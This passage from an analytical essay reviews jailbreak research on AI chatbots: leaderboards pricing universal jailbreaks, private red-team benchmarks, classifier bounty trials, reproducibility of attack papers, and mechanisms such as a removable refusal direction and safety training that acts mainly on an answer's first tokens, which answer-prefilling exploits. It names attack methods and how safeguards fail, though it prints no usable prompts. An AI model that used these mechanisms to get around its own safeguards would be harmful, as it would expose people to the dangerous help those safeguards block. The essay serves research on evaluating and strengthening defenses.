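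A jailbreak with a severity rating of zero can still be scientifically interesting. If a harmless-looking request gets past a classifier, other researchers may want to know why, and whether the same approach works on more dangerous tasks. They can't learn either from the rating. A journal or conference that judged papers by severity would favor discoveries of dangerous abilities over explanations of how safeguards fail.

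These effects on researchers are predictions, since both scales are too new for anyone to have measured responses to them. The Amazon case also points to an incentive that neither scale controls. Amazon's unpublished report helped get a commercial model suspended, apparently because officials heard about it. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants a quick response may conclude that talking to the government works better than waiting for the developer or writing a paper. Few independent researchers could do what Amazon did, but large companies can, including those that sell competing models.

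## What is learned from private tests of commercial models

Amazon's report on Fable 5 is one of many tests of commercial models whose details outsiders never see. Academic researchers, such as Nguyen and colleagues, more often test small models that anyone can download, because these are cheap to run and don't change without notice. A commercial chatbot also has classifiers, usage monitoring, and staff who can close accounts. A successful jailbreak of Llama 2 shows that its refusal training failed, but not whether these other defenses would have stopped the same request.

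Much of the evidence about current products comes from the developers, testers they hire, bounty hunters and a few organizations that publish rankings. These groups test the systems that people use, but they keep much of their material private, and some do business with the developers. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will lead to meaningful oversight.

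### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the nonprofit run by Adam Gleave, launched a leaderboard that ranks models by what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. For the test, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and forums, and built software to combine them. They randomly drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

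They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. They tried the combinations that worked on at least half of these on 24 new requests, then tested those that again worked on at least half on all 72. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area. The first stage alone took 240,000 prompts across the four main models.

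| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

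A price has an advantage over an attack success rate because it accounts for how many attempts the attacker needed. But FAR.AI's prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are much more useful for ranking models than for estimating what a criminal would spend. They also cover only the search for a jailbreak, not later uses of it.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that none of the 1,500 combinations was universal against them. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations would. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so there could still be many universal jailbreaks that a short random search would probably miss.

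Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, such as GCG, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well against the most robust models. The leaderboard is therefore a static test, and static tests made Circuit Breakers and PIGuard look much stronger than they were. FAR.AI openly presents the leaderboard as a minimum standard, which can expose weak models but is only a first step toward showing that a model is robust.

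The judge probably made the counts too low. When the researchers checked it against human labels for 600 responses, it had wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to be scored at 75%. The errors can't have been spread that evenly, because 385 expert combinations passed against Grok 4.5, but some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. The judge's miss rate for well-defended models is poorly known, because the labeled sample included only 200 responses from Claude and GPT models, both older than the two that held, and attacks on them had rarely succeeded in early tests.

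Neither the number of jailbreaks nor the price reflects how often a model refuses harmless requests. This matters for Fable 5, which had a stricter classifier when FAR.AI tested it, about two weeks after its return from a government-ordered withdrawal. Artificial Analysis' newer ranking, *Toward a safer future* (2026), scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It combines four public benchmarks with its own adversarial test.

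FAR.AI planned to update the leaderboard as new models came out. In November it published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a separate test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In this test, the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% when the attacker supplied the opening of its answer. By then OpenAI and Google had released newer models than the ones FAR.AI tested in July.

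### Gray Swan's tracker

Some of those newer models appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its two main jailbreak benchmarks cover 54 models and measure the chance that one attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In mid-November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2.3% and 3.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% and 6.2%.

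Even at these low rates, attackers can raise their chance of success by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once at a rate of 1.4%, and about a 95% chance at 5.7%. The true chances are probably lower, because requests vary in difficulty and the developer might close the account before the 50th attempt.

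Gray Swan collects attacks for its tests through public contests in its Arena, where people try to break models without knowing which ones they are. The company has held 19 contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. It relaunched the Arena in October with another $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In a November contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants, apparently for the same contest, of whom 1,179 broke at least one model. About three-quarters broke none, so an average over all participants is a poor measure of what the best ones can do.

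### Why the test items are secret

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data. AdvBench's requests, by contrast, have been public since 2023, so a developer can train a model to refuse those exact requests, either deliberately or by accident if they appear in text collected from the web. The model would then score well without getting better at refusing new requests.

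Secrecy also prevents the kind of checking that found the flaws in AdvBench. Outsiders can't look for duplicates, harmless questions or mistakes by the judge, so they have to trust the company's description of its method.

Private test items aren't entirely secret from developers, because an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. Whether the developer may keep the items or learn from them depends on its agreement with the evaluator.

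FAR.AI published its method, its judge's error rates and a few sample requests, but removed details of the successful jailbreaks. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version. This lets some outsiders check the work, though a student or an independent critic may not qualify.

### Who runs the tests

Matt Fredrikson, Andy Zou and Zico Kolter, who worked on both GCG and Circuit Breakers, co-founded Gray Swan. Fredrikson is its chief executive, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The company therefore has unusual expertise, but readers also have several reasons to want an outside check of its work.

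The company also sells evaluations to model developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers a steady supply of attacks for training a model and findings they can cite when they release it. If those attacks resemble the ones in the private benchmarks, customers' models could gain an advantage in the ranking. Nothing public shows that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to rule out because the benchmark items are private. On December 2 the tracker added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is Gray Swan's own line of defended models, so the company appears to be grading its own product alongside its competitors'.

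FAR.AI also tests models for developers. An evaluator with no such ties would have less to lose by publishing a bad result, but it might also lack the access and experience needed to find one.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most developers about tests of its own safeguards. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen prompts and answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version.

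Before publishing, Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for jailbreaking a prototype defense. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single technique. Nobody succeeded on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a milder version. This version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with 10,000 machine-written prompts. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

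In February 2025 Anthropic opened the new system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The two trials differed in their questions, prizes and participants, so the extra refusals may not be the only reason the prototype did better. Even so, the prototype's 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are not evidence about the version that was practical to use.

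*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A first check that takes little compute examines the model's internal signals in every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which examines the prompt and answer together. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If these figures hold up, Anthropic made the classifiers both stronger and less disruptive to ordinary users, which defenses rarely achieve. But the testers spent less than half as many hours as participants in the 2025 demonstration, and Anthropic ran the test.

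*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, soon qualified this success. It presented an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack used only information about whether the system had blocked each message, but it triggered a very large number of blocks, which a developer monitoring the account could notice.

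### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has tested commercial models since 2023, often in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes results for models released up to October 2025. The testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, but doing so had become much harder for some systems. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made one model answer questions about biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

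The Institute compares two models without naming them, so readers can't tell whether one company improved its defenses or the second model came from a more careful company. The time an expert needs also depends on the expert's skill. But small differences in skill can't explain a fortyfold difference, and the need for a new attack suggests a real change in the defense.

Progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute gives two examples of how much the effort needed for an attack varies: biological misuse took five hours to unlock while other harmful content took ten minutes, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones (Davies, 2025). More capable models did not resist attacks much better. In data from a contest run with Gray Swan, scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).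 The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

### Whether robustness is rising

Some people who doubted that defenses could work are now more hopeful. Gleave, who has spent a decade on the subject, was fairly pessimistic until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview about the leaderboard on The Cognitive Revolution. The two models that withstood attacks in July came from companies that had spent more than a year adding and testing layers of safeguards. In 2023, by contrast, the same GCG strings worked on several companies' products.

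A skeptic can reply that attackers now know less about what they are attacking. Companies don't publish every detail of their classifiers, and outsiders often can't tell which layer caused a refusal. Knowing these details can help an attacker, as Nasr and colleagues found with MELON. A company that closes suspicious accounts also cuts short the repeated attempts that many attacks need. Outside researchers may then report fewer jailbreaks simply because they have lost access.

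This explains some of the apparent improvement, but probably not all of it. Anthropic invited the participants in its 2025 demonstration to attack the system and published the system's general design, so neither account bans nor secrecy about the design can explain why so few got through. The Institute's seven-hour result is also hard to attribute to bans, since the Institute was working with the companies. The best evidence of progress is about a few companies' protections against the most dangerous requests, mainly those about biological and chemical weapons. It doesn't cover open-weight models or every company's products.

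Account bans are still a legitimate defense. A search for a jailbreak that triggers thousands of blocks is much harder to finish if the developer keeps closing the attacker's accounts. But bans do much less against someone who gets a finished jailbreak from a forum and needs to use it only once. A developer could measure how much bans help by having an outside team attack the same system twice, first with bans off and then with them on, and publishing both results.

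## Whether preprints and workshops build lasting knowledge

Private tests give the best picture of current products, but outsiders can rarely build on them. Public papers should be more useful to other researchers. They add to knowledge if later researchers can reproduce, explain or build on their results, or compare them with others. If each paper only replaces the last one with a higher success rate or a newer target model, researchers keep publishing without adding lasting knowledge.

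### Rebuilding 30 attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* tested whether other people could reproduce published attacks. For each paper, one AI agent planned the work, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers, 22 with the help of official code and 8 from the text alone. The researchers then ran each attack under conditions as close to the original paper's as they could manage, and calculated

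gap = rebuilt success rate − reported success rate

The mean gap was only +0.26 percentage points, and the gaps ranged from −16 to +20. Because positive and negative gaps cancel out, the mean absolute gap of 5.7 points is a better guide to how far off a typical result was. (Three of the printed gaps don't match the success rates beside them. Recalculating from the rates leaves the mean unchanged and raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9.)

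Most of these papers therefore reported rates that others could roughly reproduce. But the sample favored papers that were easy to check, since only those with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench qualified. The repairs were also one-sided. The agents made a second, deeper attempt only when an attack fell more than 10 points short of its reported rate, and kept the new version only if it did no worse. They did not re-examine attacks that beat their reported rates, although the researchers attribute the largest gain partly to stronger retries, which the original may not have had. The repairs covered six attacks and raised the mean. Without them it would have been between 1 and 2 points below zero, which is still small.

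Reproduced attacks averaged about 2 points above their reported success rates when official code was available and about 4.5 points below when it was not. In a separate test of five attacks, agents given only the papers' text reached an average success rate of 66.5%, and agents that could also read the code reached 86.3%, compared with the 77.0% the papers reported. For one of the five, access to the code raised the rate by 48.6 points, so a paper's text can leave out details that largely determine whether its attack works.

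### When a reproduced number matters

Researchers can reproduce a result and still learn little from it. *Jailbreak Foundry* used each paper's own definition of success, so any lenient definitions carried over. The original target models were also old. DeepInception's reported success rate on GPT-4 was 41.6%, and the rebuilt version reached 42.0%. In a second test of all 30 attacks on ten models with a single judge, DeepInception scored 0% on GPT-5.1.

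The second test is more informative than the reproduced rates. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Yet one attack succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 82% of the time, and a different attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 94% of the time. A researcher who tested either model with a single attack could have reached very different conclusions depending on which attack they chose.

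In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), working for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, implemented twelve known attacks and chose the settings that worked best on three trial models. In some cases they could not reproduce the published success rates. They attribute this to differing definitions of success, newer models, and attacks that work mainly on the models they were tuned on.

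They then tested eight open-weight models. Across the eleven attacks they could score, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they recognized the jailbreak or failed to understand the disguised request. These figures are rough because the automated judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe.

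The two projects' findings are compatible because *Jailbreak Foundry* copied each paper's conditions, while Maple and colleagues applied their own requests, models and standard of harm. Published success rates therefore seem mostly accurate under the original conditions but a poor guide to results under other conditions.

### Speed, review and correction

Preprints, workshops and main conferences differ in how quickly they publish a result and in what happens when the result turns out to be wrong.

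| | Preprint | Workshop | Main conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to appear | Days | About a month | Four to seven months |
| Review | Basic screening | Quick review by specialists | Several reviewers, often with a reply from the authors |
| Correction | Authors can post a new version at any time | Often only through the preprint | Usually no way to attach a correction |
| Retraction | Authors can withdraw it, but old versions stay online | Often no formal publication to retract | Nobody can force the authors to withdraw it |

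Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that machine learning has no official way to correct its record. Journals can publish corrections and force retractions, but the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editors who can do this after a paper is accepted. A critic can post a public comment or a separate preprint, but many readers of the original paper will never see it. One published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper.

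A preprint is easier to correct than a conference paper, if its authors want to correct it. Conference publication may also add little to what a preprint has already made known. Other researchers had broken Circuit Breakers before it appeared at NeurIPS, so anyone who relied only on the conference would have learned of the defense but not its problems.

Conference reviewers catch some errors, but they have more and more papers to read. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), which also reports that about a fifth of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author who would review other papers in return. ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a randomized study of reviewers' use of language models. Such models may help reviewers. *The ML Community Must Build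 an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (2025) cites a study at ICLR 2025 in which 26.6% of reviewers revised their reports after getting suggestions from a language model.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 published papers. The average NeurIPS paper had 3.8 flagged mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. People checked 316 of the flags and confirmed 83.2% of them. Most mistakes were minor, but the checker found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers. The rate was 36.0% for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal without conference deadlines. The study did not check preprints that had never passed review, so it can't show how many mistakes reviewers remove.

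Conferences have begun to reward researchers for checking old results. The organizers announced in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 and ran mainly as workshops in its early years, would become an official track at the December 2026 conference. They acknowledge that reproducibility studies fare badly when judged on novelty, and they welcome careful failures to reproduce a result. Papers must first pass review at TMLR, so this route is slower than posting a critique online.

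### A claim about Scots Gaelic

One early jailbreak result shows how a claim can spread before anyone checks it. In October 2023, Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University posted *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They translated harmful AdvBench requests into languages scarce in training data. They reported that GPT-4 gave harmful answers nearly half the time in Zulu or Scots Gaelic, compared with less than 1% in English. Combining several such languages raised the success rate to about 79%, but also gave the attacker extra attempts.

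The claim spread quickly. ITPro reported that the researchers had gotten the chatbot to explain in Scots Gaelic how to make explosives. In December, the paper won the best paper award from among 121 submissions at a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modeling, according to Brown University's computer science department (Brown CS, 2024).

In February 2024, Souly and colleagues published their failed attempt to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result. The original paper had shown a shortened answer that appeared to begin bomb-making instructions, but the complete answers Souly and colleagues got contained nothing usable about explosives. In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) recall that the original claim excited them and that they set out to reproduce it, not refute it.

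The correction took only four months, partly thanks to the preprint system. But it appeared in a different paper, so someone who found only the original could easily miss it. The original still had some value, since researchers continue to study how unevenly safety training covers different languages, as *Minionese* (2026) does with a multilingual benchmark.

StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built in response, also first appeared at a workshop, at ICLR 2024, and then at NeurIPS that December. Nguyen and colleagues were still using its rubric in October 2026. Another workshop had given its top prize to the paper whose best-known figure did not hold up, and StrongREJECT showed why. Neither case is a good reason to trust or dismiss workshops in general.

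### Shared benchmarks and contest data

Jailbreak papers clearly build on one another in their benchmarks. About 10% of StrongREJECT's requests came from AdvBench and another 10% from Shen and colleagues' work on user-made jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues took up StrongREJECT's point that a model can fail to help even when it doesn't refuse. Their standard gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harm as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it would score low on the first and high on the second.

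In contests, many people attack the same models under the same rules, so researchers can use the data to study questions that they couldn't answer from a paper about a single attack. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, used contest data to compare models' robustness with their capability. Li and colleagues also published conversations from their human tests, so other teams can test later defenses on them.

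Some of the newest material is harder to reuse. MLCommons keeps its prompts, code and attack names private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on them. Authorized auditors and researchers can apply to see the evidence, and one member organization has reviewed the attack code. This allows some checking, but an ordinary research group cannot study one of the attacks to find out why it works.

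### Explanations of why refusal is fragile

The best evidence that knowledge accumulates is research on what happens inside a model when it refuses a request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared the numbers that models compute while reading harmful and harmless requests. They averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a "direction", a pattern that can be stronger or weaker in the model's internal state.

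This direction appeared to control refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation would be. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it mainly endangers open-weight models.

Other researchers then tested the claim that a single direction controls refusal and found it too simple. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), found families of directions that could control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Minionese*, separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. If so, a monitor could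 look for that representation, though attackers have beaten such monitors before.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks that a model cannot do. The directions for different kinds of refusal were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

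The 2024 finding therefore holds in a narrower form. A single direction can be used to control refusal, but it isn't the whole mechanism. Joad and colleagues used only three models, all fairly small, so their account may need revising too.

Qi and colleagues approached the problem from the model's output in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A token is one of the fragments in which a model writes. At each position in an answer, researchers can measure how much safety training has changed the model's choice of the next token:

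D = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)), summed over all possible next tokens w

Here p(w) is the probability that the model gives to token w after safety training, and q(w) is the probability it gave before. D is zero if training changed nothing. Qi and colleagues found that the differences were largely in the first few tokens, so safety training had mostly taught models to begin with a refusal. When they made a model without safety training more likely to start its answers with a refusal, it became about as safe as a safety-trained one.

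If a model gets past its opening words without refusing, little of its safety training remains to stop it. This account, from 2024, helps explain why GCG, which tries to make a model start its answer agreeably, works. It also fits a model released two years later. In FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the safeguards largely failed once the attacker had supplied the opening of the model's answer.

Defense researchers have built on the same idea. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes several defenses that protect the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) aims to extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of harmful answers, its method suppressed the harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and the models better resisted attacks that supply an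 answer's opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. Overwriting that decision still made the replies safer or less safe, so attackers may target the decision itself. Only adaptive attacks can show whether these deeper changes make a model harder to jailbreak, but researchers at least have a stated mechanism to test.

### Retired targets, repeated ideas and untested defenses

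Much of the literature goes out of date faster than these explanations. A success rate describes one model at one time, and developers replace models quickly. Of the 30 reported rates that *Jailbreak Foundry* tried to reproduce, 29 were for GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, partly because the researchers picked the newest GPT model in each paper. OpenAI has since released successors to all three. Developers can also change a model without renaming it. Chao and colleagues found in June 2024 that GCG's success rate on GPT models had fallen to about 5%, probably because of safety patches.

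Open-weight models are more stable, but many researchers rent access to them. Maple and colleagues chose ten models and lost access to two before finishing because the hosting company changed what it offered. Even with the same model, Chao and colleagues saw success rates differ by 1 to 3 percentage points between a hosted copy and one they ran themselves.

Many attack papers also repeat old ideas. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, an ICLR 2026 paper, used language models to break down the attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. The models extracted 16,901 "skills", such as pretending that a request is academic, which the researchers reduced to about 397 building blocks. Most of that reduction must come from repetition within papers, since the average paper surely doesn't contain 500 different ideas. Better evidence that papers repeat one another is that attacks published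 after August 15, 2024 were largely new combinations of building blocks found in earlier ones.

This supports Rando's complaint about incremental papers. But *Adversarial Déjà Vu* also uses the repetition to propose a defense, in which training on the building blocks prepares a model for attacks it has not seen. Similar attacks can therefore be useful when analyzed together, even if few of them taught anyone much when they appeared.

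Defenses that outsiders never retest may be the larger waste. Mia and colleagues counted 63 distinct defenses, while the largest independent retest, by Nasr and colleagues, covered twelve. Nobody has counted how many of the rest have faced a serious attack by outsiders. A defense that nobody retests keeps its original success rate in the literature, and later researchers can claim progress by comparing their results with it. Retesting is slow, and sometimes the necessary code isn't public, as with JBShield.

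### Research by AI agents

In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needs an attack designed around it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) gave some support to that view when it tested early AI agents on breaking published defenses of image classifiers. The best agent broke 18 of 24 defenses written as exercises but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code, which is much messier.

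Agents have since become much better at this work. *Claudini* gave them a library of published attacks, a fixed computing budget and a score to improve. Their best algorithm got past OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens text for other models, on 80% of 40 harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the agents' algorithm succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier one. Those tests only required making the model print one particular word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful task.

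*Claudini* proposes that every defense should at least survive attacks developed this way. That seems a reasonable minimum, because developing them would take researchers far less work than designing each attack by hand. Such attacks cannot yet replace one based on a close reading of the defense. The agents used unrelated models to develop the algorithm that beat Meta-SecAlign, so it was a stronger general attack, not one tailored to that defense. The method also requires access to a model's weights.

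Automation could help most with work that earns researchers little credit, such as rerunning old attacks on new models. If an attack takes half an hour to rebuild, someone can rerun the whole collection of attacks whenever a new model appears, so findings about them can outlast the models they were first tested on. *Jailbreak Foundry* so far covers only attacks. The paper suggests rebuilding defenses in the same way and testing every attack against every defense, which would quickly show which published defenses still work against known attacks.

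Automated reproduction can also mislead. When the researchers used a different model for planning, the success rate of one rebuilt attack fell from 100% to 46%. Someone who saw only the lower figure might have blamed the original paper. An agent could also match a reported rate with an attack that works differently, so the researchers compared four of the rebuilt attacks with the originals by hand.

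The same tools make it easier to produce the papers that Rando would rather not see. One *Claudini* run tries 100 variations, and few contain a new idea. The two best agents ran on models from different companies, yet independently produced the same idea. If many groups use similar agents, they may submit near-identical attacks to reviewers who already have too much to read.

Conferences can influence whether researchers use agents more to produce small variations on attacks or to retest old defenses. If conferences accept each small improvement as a new attack, agents will supply plenty. The NeurIPS reproducibility track, by contrast, accepts AI-assisted studies and negative results, so a researcher who has agents retest twenty old defenses could publish the results even if the attacks contain nothing new.
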